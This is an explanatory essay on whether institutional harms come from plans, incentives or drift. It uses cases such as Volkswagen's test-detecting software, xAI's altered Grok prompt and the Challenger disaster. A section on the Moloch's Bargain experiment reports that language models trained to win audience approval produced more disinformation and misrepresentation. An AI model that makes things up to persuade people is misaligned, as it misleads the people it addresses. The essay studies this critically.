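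Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, drew a more permissive conclusion. On Dentith's definition, a conspiracy needs only a group of people with a plan and a goal who take some steps to keep the public from noticing. Dentith argued that critics make conspiracies look rare by refusing to count those that have come to light or that officials have confirmed. On this view, investigators should judge each theory on its own evidence, asking how likely such a plot was beforehand, how well the evidence supports it, and how it compares with the alternatives. Sometimes every serious alternative is a conspiracy, as when the Russian exile Alexander Litvinenko was killed in London with polonium, a rare and very expensive poison. The main dispute was whether the Russian state had ordered the murder or dissidents had staged it to make the state look responsible.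 A British inquiry blamed the state.

If the public dismisses conspiracy theories as a class, real conspirators can answer any question by calling it a conspiracy theory. Pigden wrote in a later paper, *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, that a policy of never believing such theories would be "a political disaster".

*Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) defends a general suspicion of such theories, which Dentith and Pigden reject. Suspicious readers can object to Dentith's broad definition of conspiracy. It includes surprise parties, as Dentith accepts, and counting these makes conspiracies common but doesn't show how often insurers plot against patients. It is sound to judge each theory on its evidence, but an estimate of how likely a plot was beforehand has to come from similar cases.

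### How a company can intend something

So far the planners have been people, but journalists and courts also say that a company intended something, and it is not obvious whose intention that would be. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. Unlike a crowd at a bus stop, a company with a board, a budget and a way of settling contradictions between its decisions may qualify.

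A vote among three managers shows why the company's view can differ from its members' views. They are considering a new claims model, and company policy is to launch it if and only if it is both safe and legal.

| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each manager's own views are consistent. Most managers think the model is safe and most think it is legal, which under the policy means launching, but most also think the company should not launch. If the managers vote on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results, the company launches on the basis that the model is both safe and legal, which only Ana believes. If they vote directly on the launch, the company holds back but can't say which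 condition the model failed, since a majority thinks it met each one.

The company can even launch a model that none of its managers thinks it should launch. This happens if there is a third condition, that the model must be affordable, and each of the three managers rejects a different condition, because each condition still passes by two votes to one.

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it must work for any consistent set of individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Groups have to relax one of these conditions, and many do so by voting on the reasons and letting the conclusion follow. The company's view on the launch then no longer depends simply on what its members think about the launch. List and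 Pettit concluded that such a group can have its own views and goals, and can bear responsibility in addition to its members.

An investigator who interviewed the managers in the three-condition case would find that none of them had favoured the launch. The launch would still be a decision rather than a malfunction, and the voting procedure would explain it better than the managers' private opinions. Who chose the procedure would also matter, because a chair who wanted the launch and knew how the others leaned could get it by having them vote on the conditions instead of the launch itself.

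None of this makes the harm intentional. The company in the example concluded that its model was safe, so if the model hurts patients, the company was mistaken. To say that the company intended the harm, an investigator would need to show that it had adopted the harm as a goal or a means through its procedures. For instance, the board might approve a budget that balances only if valid claims go unpaid, and the company might then correct any team that refused too few claims. In principle, this could happen without any single manager choosing that result, so the usual idea of a plan, in which people choose the harm, does not cover this case.

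### Volkswagen and Grok

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Senior staff hid the cheating by blaming the people who ran the tests, as Dentith notes. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its new diesel models.

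Michael Horn, the head of its American business, then told Congress that a couple of software engineers were to blame. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and admitted to a wider plan. Supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell, so they had backed the cheating software. Some years later, parts in some of the cars began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining their exhaust systems, so they changed the software to recognise tests more reliably. This repair is very hard to explain as an accident, because the engineers were making the deception work better.

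Even here, the plan was to deceive the regulators in order to sell the cars, and the pollution was a side effect that the engineers knew about. They would presumably have been delighted if they could have built an equally cheap and powerful car that ran clean on the road.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked it to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

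After ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted the company as saying that the change had bypassed its review process and that the company would add checks on what employees could alter. IT-Online reported that xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

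If xAI's account is right, somebody changed the instructions on purpose. The strangest replies were probably still a side effect, since inserting a political message into answers about baseball salaries does little to spread it. It is less clear whether that person acted alone. Musk had publicly accused South African politicians of pushing for the genocide of white people, so some outsiders suspected that an order came from higher up. His statements are evidence of a possible motive, but not of an order. Volkswagen's first story is a reason for caution, because a company may blame a few employees whether or not they acted alone. The edit history and the messages sent in the hours before the change would be much better evidence of who was involved. Publishing the prompts makes a repeat easier to catch, if Grok runs on the published text.

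### Are safety warnings a strategy?

In the Volkswagen and Grok cases, investigators could examine software. It is harder to judge the accusation that AI companies warn about the dangers of their own products to achieve *regulatory capture*, which means steering regulation to a company's or an industry's advantage. Most of the companies' conduct is public, and the dispute is over their motives.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this theory, frightening forecasts lead to strict rules that only the richest developers can afford to follow, and smaller rivals drop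 out. Anthropic had by then opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols.

The charge came up again in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports a claim by the investor Gavin Baker. Baker said he had heard from several people that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected it might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, and the claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand. The general point about compliance costs is stronger. Kahn, who favours regulation, accepts that large firms probably comply with rules more easily than small ones do.

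Anthropic's main answer is that the rules it supports exempt small companies. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) said that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers and that it would be foolish to harm them. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that he had "mixed feelings" about an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, because he thought its tests were too rigid.

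The exemption is strong evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. If Anthropic planned to succeed by burdening startups, exempting them would defeat the plan. The exemption is weaker evidence against a plan to burden rivals too big to qualify for it, or large companies that release their models for anyone to download.

In October 2026 Anthropic faced nearly the opposite accusation. *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER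 Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argued that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that it read like business interests winning out over safety.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post written in reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, that its risk threshold came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He added that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left state regulation unconstrained. Mowshowitz was not persuaded on the power to halt a model, because he thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous one first and argue in court later. He also thought Anthropic seemed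 to be putting its business first.

Sacks and Hashim both infer that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest, Sacks because it asks for too much regulation and Hashim because it asks for too little. Each could be right about a particular proposal. But if supporting a strict bill and supporting a weak one both count as proof of capture, the theory would fit anything the company did. To make the charge testable, critics have to say what advantage they think Anthropic is seeking.

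If Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors, it would likely oppose exemptions for small firms and support a government that can easily block other companies' models. The leaked draft's position on blocking is evidence against this motive. If Anthropic wants weak federal rules to displace stronger state ones, it would likely warn of danger in public and ask for weaker rules in private. The draft is unusually good evidence of what it asks for in private, because Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices, and it fits this motive fairly well. It also fits a company that believes its own warnings but distrusts the government. Anthropic had some reason to worry about how officials would use a power to block models, because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of its models in June 2026.

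The companies also disagree with one another, which counts against any theory of a joint strategy, so an investigator would have to make the case against each company separately. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In September 2026, OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

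The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's response to a bill that exempts small firms, leaves stronger state laws in force and makes the company's own models easier to block. A company trying to burden small rivals would gain nothing from such a bill, and a company that wanted weak rules would oppose it. A company that meant its warnings should be willing to accept it, though it might still ask for safeguards against abuse. Anthropic's promised revision of its draft is a partial test. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He offered only to continue discussing how much the government must prove before a court blocks a model.

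## The view that incentives produce harm without a plan

Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture assume that somebody there chose the outcome. Supporters of incentive explanations think people assume this too readily. When many people each pursue ordinary aims, their combined choices can produce something that looks planned, and an investigator who looks for the planner may find only staff doing what their employer pays them to do. The refusals at the insurer would then be the result of such choices, though nobody planned them.

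### Invisible-hand explanations

Nozick called such an account an invisible-hand explanation. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed the idea in 1978 and set a demanding standard for it. She considered patterns so orderly that people naturally assume somebody designed them. On her account, anyone who denies that such a pattern had a designer has to identify a process that could have produced it instead, one in which people pursue their own concerns separately and together create the pattern without aiming at it.

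The economist Carl Menger's account of money is a standard example of an outcome that nobody planned. In a market without money, a farmer who wants shoes may find that the shoemaker has no use for grain. The farmer does better to swap the grain for something most traders will take, such as silver, and buy the shoes with that. Each person who does this makes silver a little easier to pass on, so the next person has more reason to accept it. Eventually everybody takes silver, as if a king had decreed it.

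In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguished an aggregative model, in which separate actions add up to a pattern, from an evolutionary one, in which a pattern survives because of what it does. She argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two. Whether a practice was planned does not determine whether it is useful, so one that arose without a planner may do nobody any good.

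The two models also require different evidence. If clerks at the insurer copied a colleague's trick of asking for one more document, that would explain how the practice arose. To explain why it persists five years later, an investigator would have to find out what happens to a team that stops.

*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987) argues that even the aggregative model combines two tasks that no single form of explanation can perform. One is to tell the history of how a pattern arose, and the other is to show that people with certain dispositions would tend to produce it. In an investigation, for example, an economist may show convincingly that the insurer's bonuses would tend to produce too many refusals, but the refusals may still have come from the mislabelled claims.

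### Threshold cascades

Small differences in how readily people copy one another can completely change what a group does. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

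Suppose ten reviewers at the insurer are each deciding whether to start refusing valid claims on thin grounds. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already be doing it before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The reviewer at 0 starts unprompted, the reviewer at 1 joins, which brings in the reviewer at 2, and so on until all ten are doing it. A second team has the same average threshold, 4.5, but five of its reviewers have thresholds of 0 and five have thresholds of 9. The first five start at once, and the other five never join because each is waiting for nine colleagues.

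If one person's threshold in the original team were 2 instead of 1, the reviewer at 0 would still begin, but nobody would follow a single colleague, so the practice would stop with that reviewer.

Granovetter made the same change in a crowd of 100 and imagined the newspaper reports before and after. One would describe a crowd of radicals rioting, and the other a demented troublemaker who broke a window while solid citizens looked on. But 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

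If r(t) is the share of the group taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and participation stops growing when F(r) = r. How much thresholds vary can therefore matter as much as their average. In a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the riot stops growing at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everybody joins if it is 13.

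This makes it harder to learn much from replacing people. Suppose the insurer replaces the reviewer who goes first with the most scrupulous applicant it can find, who has a threshold of 9. If it does so before the practice begins, nobody in the team will go first and the refusals never start. If it waits until everyone has joined, the newcomer finds nine colleagues already doing it and joins them. So replacing one person can prevent the harm even when that person had no plan, and the same replacement can fail a month later.

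### Harm from people not inclined to it

Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, used the same two teams of ten to introduce a more realistic model. Every member of an institution in this model needs some pressure before doing harm, and the institution's rules, rewards and hierarchy do not supply enough by themselves. An outside shock then pushes a few people into harmful conduct, and their example adds to the pressure on their colleagues. Some members influence others more than the rest do, and members who start doing harm do not stop.

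Harris and Topaz proved exactly when such an institution is safe. Each member has a *net threshold*, the pressure needed to push them into causing harm minus the pressure the institution already puts on them. A shock that tips k people or fewer cannot spread if, for every member, the combined influence of the k colleagues who affect that member most is below the net threshold. If that influence reaches the net threshold for even one member, some shock of that size will spread.

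For example, suppose a reviewer would give way under 10 units of pressure and the bonus scheme supplies 7, leaving a net threshold of 3. A bad example from the supervisor would add 2 units, and one from either of two teammates would add 0.6. The reviewer can withstand the supervisor and one teammate (2.6 units) but not all three (3.2 units). If a bigger bonus raised the standing pressure to 8, the supervisor's example alone would make the reviewer give way, with no change in the reviewer's character.

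They also found a limit on how well an institution can coordinate its staff while staying safe. Colleagues have to respond to one another to get work done, and the model assumes that bad examples spread through the same relationships as useful instructions. Suppose an organisation needs every member to have two colleagues who can together exert 0.8 units of pressure. At least one of the two must then exert 0.4 or more. If any member's net threshold is 0.4 or lower, a shock to one person can spread, however the managers redraw the reporting lines. The managers could still raise the net thresholds by lowering bonuses.

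Separating groups can make harm more likely. In one example, a group that would come to cause harm on its own stays safe while it mixes freely with a steadier group, but this protection fails once about 65% of influence stays within each group. An insurer might therefore create a problem just by moving its most pressured reviewers to another building.

These results are proofs about a model, and Harris and Topaz assumed the thresholds instead of measuring them. They regard measurement as the main obstacle to using their results. The model also requires an external trigger for the harm. The trigger could be a budget crisis, but their examples include an order from above that forces a few people into harmful compliance. A cascade can therefore be planned. A manager who knew how closely the reviewers watched their supervisor could instruct only the supervisor and rely on imitation to spread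 the harm.

### Explaining a practice by its benefits

People often explain a practice by asking who gains from it. For example, an insurer saves money when valid claims go unpaid, so they conclude that the savings must be why the refusals continue. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists for relying on this kind of argument. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he thought such claims made no sense as explanations until somebody showed how individuals' choices brought the result about. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster had set five conditions that a practice must meet before its benefits to a group can explain it.

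| Elster's condition | What it would mean at the insurer |
|---|---|
| The practice produces the benefit | Requests for extra documents lower payouts |
| The benefit is good for the group | Senior managers meet their profit targets |
| The people following the practice do not intend the benefit | Clerks ask for documents in order to close files |
| The group does not recognise where the benefit comes from | Senior managers see low payouts and credit good management |
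| The benefit keeps the practice going, by way of the group | Senior managers give more staff to teams with low payouts, so those teams' habits spread |

The explanation depends mostly on the feedback loop in the last row. Without it, the savings are only a coincidence, and the clerks would ask for the extra documents even if the company gained nothing. An investigator can also test for the loop. If senior managers stopped assigning staff according to payouts, the paperwork should gradually shrink.

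Elster thought that very few explanations in social science met all five conditions. One candidate was the economists' argument that firms come to maximise profits because competition drives out those that don't. Something similar could happen among insurers. A company that paid every valid claim would have to charge more, and if customers could compare prices but not refusals, it would lose business to companies that refused more valid claims. To support this explanation, an investigator would need evidence that more generous insurers had shrunk or closed.

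The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxist explanations of this type. He argued that people can have good reason to believe a practice persists because of its benefits before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did with useful traits before Darwin. In the insurer's case, refusals might rise in the offices where they save the most money and fall where they save little. Cohen could then reasonably say that the savings explain the refusals. But a plan would produce the same pattern, so telling a plan from incentives still requires the mechanism that Elster asked for.

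The condition that the group must not recognise the source of its benefit can easily fail. Once a finance director works out that the paperwork produces the savings and protects it for that reason, the director's intention explains why the paperwork continues. The insurer is then in much the same position as when its committee voted to keep a profitable fault.

### Structural risk from AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought this way of thinking to AI risk in 2019. They complained that talk of misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before a harm, when its causes may lie much further back. One of their examples was the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to widen the war, though the trains ran as intended and no one had to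 misuse them.

AI could change governments' incentives in a similar way. If AI helped one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Competition can also change how governments use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former U.S. deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. If both sides hold that view and each fears the other will go first, they may both build weapons that neither wanted.

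*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, warns against treating structural risks as a separate category, because bad incentives can also lead to accidents and misuse. One reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised that switching off the emergency brake would probably make the car less safe.

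*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) extended the concern to AI systems that interact. Such systems may fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, or come into conflict when their goals differ. They may also cooperate when people would prefer them to compete, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high. One cause the report lists is selection pressure, meaning that training and competition can favour behaviour nobody asked for.

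### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, stands for competition that forces people to give up what they value.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen and Llama, of about eight billion parameters each. They instructed the models to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, and to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played an audience of 20 simulated people, who each chose one version. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the versions on the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text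 feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

Afterwards they ran each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and had GPT-4o, a larger model, check the messages for problems. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with it before training | After training |
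|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou checked two models for five problems, including populist language and encouragement of dangerous acts. In nine of the ten cases, the problem became more common after training. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one case, the source article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

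Most of the other changes were small. Llama's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 23 to about 27. The disinformation check flagged only figures missing from the source, so it would have caught trivial inventions and missed false claims without numbers. Llama's social media posts improved on this measure even as they won more often. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

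The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices. The experiment doesn't show whether the dishonesty helped to win them over. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no additional customers, which suggests that it sometimes didn't. A direct test would be to remove the invented details from the winning messages and check whether they still won. If they did, the inventions would be a by-product of training rather than something the audience's votes had favoured.

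Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can reward success, tell a model to be truthful, and end up with more false statements than before, though nobody involved wanted them.

### Somebody sets the incentives

El and Zou chose to reward the audience's approval, and they could also have rewarded accuracy. People set most incentives, as when a board approves bonuses or a legislature writes the rules for a market. The main objection to incentive explanations is that they blame the system and excuse these people, who have the most power to prevent the harm.

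Defenders can reply that often no single person set the incentives. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) argues that the purposes behind an institution's rules are generally the local aims of various participants, not those of a grand designer. For example, business owners used double-entry bookkeeping to keep the people who handled their money honest. On nineteenth-century American railways, workers resisting their employers won "featherbedding" rules, which required more staff than the job needed. At the insurer, the personnel department may have written the bonus scheme, the operations department the target for closing files, and the purchasing department the vendor's contract, without any of them considering the combined effect.

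The person who could change the incentives may face incentives too. Suppose that paying every valid claim would add $200 to a yearly premium. A chief executive whose company was the only one to do this would lose customers to cheaper rivals and might lose their job. A law that made every insurer pay would remove that disadvantage. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, legislatures and courts can impose such rules within a country, but no authority can impose them on rival states.

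These replies explain why powerful people often leave bad incentives alone, but they don't clear those people of blame. A board that learns its bonuses are causing harm and keeps them has made a decision, as the insurer's committee did when it voted to keep the faulty model. The same applies to AI developers. Before El and Zou's experiment, a firm that trained a sales model on customers' choices might not have considered that the model could make false claims, but a firm that has read the results and doesn't check for such claims is knowingly taking a risk.

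A company that says competition leaves it no choice can be asked whether it would support a rule that binds its rivals too. A company that refuses valid claims only to keep up with its rivals should welcome the rule, so one that lobbies against it probably likes the savings. Support for the rule is not conclusive, because a large company may back it for the burden it puts on smaller ones.

El and Zou tried to repeat their experiment on one of OpenAI's models through the company's training service. OpenAI's system rejected the election training as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media training. So OpenAI had the power to block training it considered harmful, and had decided which kinds to block. But its refusal did not prevent the election training elsewhere, since El and Zou had already done it with Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download.

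### When "the incentives did it" explains nothing

People can find an incentive for almost any conduct after the fact. If an insurer refuses valid claims, they can say it was saving money, and if it pays them, they can say it was protecting its reputation. Someone who would have cited incentives in either case has not explained why the insurer did one rather than the other.

*The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* acknowledges that invisible-hand accounts can look like armchair constructions with no relevance to the real world. It considers a defence by Philip Pettit, who suggested that self-interest may influence people's choices even when they aren't thinking about it. For example, a reviewer may follow habit and professional standards for years, and think about the bonus only when those habits start to cost money. The paper calls this idea helpful but expresses doubt that it fully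 reconciles economists' picture of people with the ordinary one.

On Pettit's view, reviewers who say they never think about their bonuses may be telling the truth, and the bonuses may still be keeping refusals high. Interviews therefore can't rule out an incentive explanation. They also can't support one if an investigator treats every denial as a sign that the incentive is working unnoticed.

A useful incentive explanation specifies who gained what by making which choice, and predicts where the harm will be greater. If bonuses caused the insurer's refusals, teams that earn them should refuse more valid claims than teams on a flat salary, and refusals should fall some time after the company changes the scheme. Other insurers with similar bonuses should have similar trouble, unless something such as stricter audits prevents it. If the teams on a flat salary refuse just as many valid claims,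 the bonuses are probably not the cause, and the investigator should look again at the managers and the labels.

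## The view that harm is mostly error and organisational drift

If bonuses don't explain the insurer's refusals, the mislabelled claims may. Supporters of the accident view would have started with the labels, because they think people who do harm at work are usually trying to do something else and getting it wrong. Hanlon's razor similarly advises against blaming malice for what stupidity can explain, but the strongest cases for their view involve competent people who follow procedure, check their results and still cause a disaster.

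In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why deliberate action has unexpected results. People may know too little, or they may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so badly that they don't consider the others. They may feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes, as when Marx's forecast of growing misery encouraged workers to organise against it.

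Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, points out that Merton was writing about action that involves a motive and a choice between alternatives. So evidence that the insurer's managers chose their model carefully doesn't show that they chose the refusals. Merton's third reason is the least innocent of the five, because a manager who wants the savings badly enough may prefer not to look for other consequences.

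### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems even careful people cannot prevent every accident. His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted. The whole core might have melted if someone who had just arrived had not worked out what was happening about two hours into the accident.

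Two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is *complex interaction*, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this feature, while an assembly line mostly does not. The other is *tight coupling*, in which one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody can pause, substitute or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails people understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both features. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, although they may be very rare.

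Extra safeguards don't always help, since each one is another part that can fail. It is also unclear who should be in charge, because tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the top, but often only the operators on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction.

Perrow excused fewer people than the name "normal accident theory" suggests. He thought most accidents, even in risky systems, come from the preventable failure of a single component, and that production pressure makes such failures more common. He also held the people who build dangerous systems responsible for choosing to build them, and wanted some of those systems shut down. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises the theory as needlessly pessimistic and proposes a different approach to designing for safety.

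The insurer would have trouble using Perrow's theory as a defence. Its model, claims desk and appeals office may well interact in ways nobody foresaw, but a refused claim can usually wait a week while someone checks it, so the system is loosely coupled. It would be more tightly coupled if each refusal ended a patient's nursing care the next morning.

Perrow also warned that after any accident, investigators blame the conditions they find, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. If other insurers trained their models on equally bad labels without refusing too many claims, the labels cannot be the whole explanation.

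### What Vaughan found in the Challenger records

Other accidents build up over years. *New Accident Models* calls this "drift into failure": scarcity and competition slowly push an organisation towards the edge of what is safe, often without the people involved noticing. Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of this drift. It is also an unusually good test of the rival explanations, because Vaughan began by believing a different one.

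The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

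A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years, and reported that managers short of money and time had broken safety rules. In this account, the managers knew the danger and risked other people's lives anyway. That would be deliberate wrongdoing, but not a plan in the full sense, since hardly anyone thought they wanted to lose a shuttle.

Vaughan (2004) was collecting cases of organisational misconduct and thought she had found another at NASA. *Theorizing disaster* describes how the records changed her mind. She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, videos of the public hearings, and the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She also interviewed the main participants herself. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial apparent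 rule violations against NASA's rulebooks and found that all three actions had followed the rules.

The commission, she decided, had repeatedly misunderstood how people at NASA used words:

| What the commission saw | What it took this to mean | What Vaughan concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Managers "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters before flight after flight | They ignored a safety rule | A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review |
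| Booster charts described O-ring damage as an "acceptable risk" | NASA was playing Russian roulette | Charts for other shuttle parts used the phrase too, to record that engineers had completed a required procedure |
| A 1977 memo by the NASA engineer Leon Ray contained the word "unacceptable" | Ray had condemned the design | Ray had called making "no change" unacceptable and listed fixes, which he later helped to carry out |
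| A 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" | Managers ignored an alarm | The word named an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts |

The last row is the least convincing. In his memo, Boisjoly also wrote plainly about the loss of human life and his fear of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine classification.

Vaughan thought the commission had made honest mistakes. It had three months to report, relied on staff summaries and searched the documents by keyword. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, and the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify.

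### How deviance became normal

Vaughan argued that managers kept flying with damaged seals, without breaking rules, because of what she called the *normalisation of deviance*. In this process, people come to accept, one decision at a time, something they would have rejected at the start.

The same sequence recurred for years. Engineers found O-ring damage on a booster after a flight, and NASA officially recorded it as a possible danger. The engineers then analysed the damage and found reasons to think the joint would hold, such as the second O-ring that backed up the first. NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. After it came back safely, the next review compared any new damage with the damage NASA had just accepted rather than with the original design, so nobody ever had to approve a big step.

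Engineers and managers did this together. The engineers who objected on the last night had themselves prepared the charts that called earlier damage acceptable. Vaughan gave three reasons why the process continued:

- Each decision strengthened a shared belief that the joint was safe. She called this the production of culture.
- Engineers everywhere learn to trade safety against cost and schedule, and budget cuts had made NASA work more like a business. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because a lost booster cost money and an eroded O-ring did not.
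- The organisation hid the danger without anyone having to conceal it, which she called structural secrecy. Damage appeared on some flights and not on others, so the warnings looked weak or mixed, and once they became frequent they looked routine. A day of argument among engineers shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers feared the cold but did not have enough data to prove their case. Vaughan argued that the participants accepted the cold as they had accepted every earlier anomaly.

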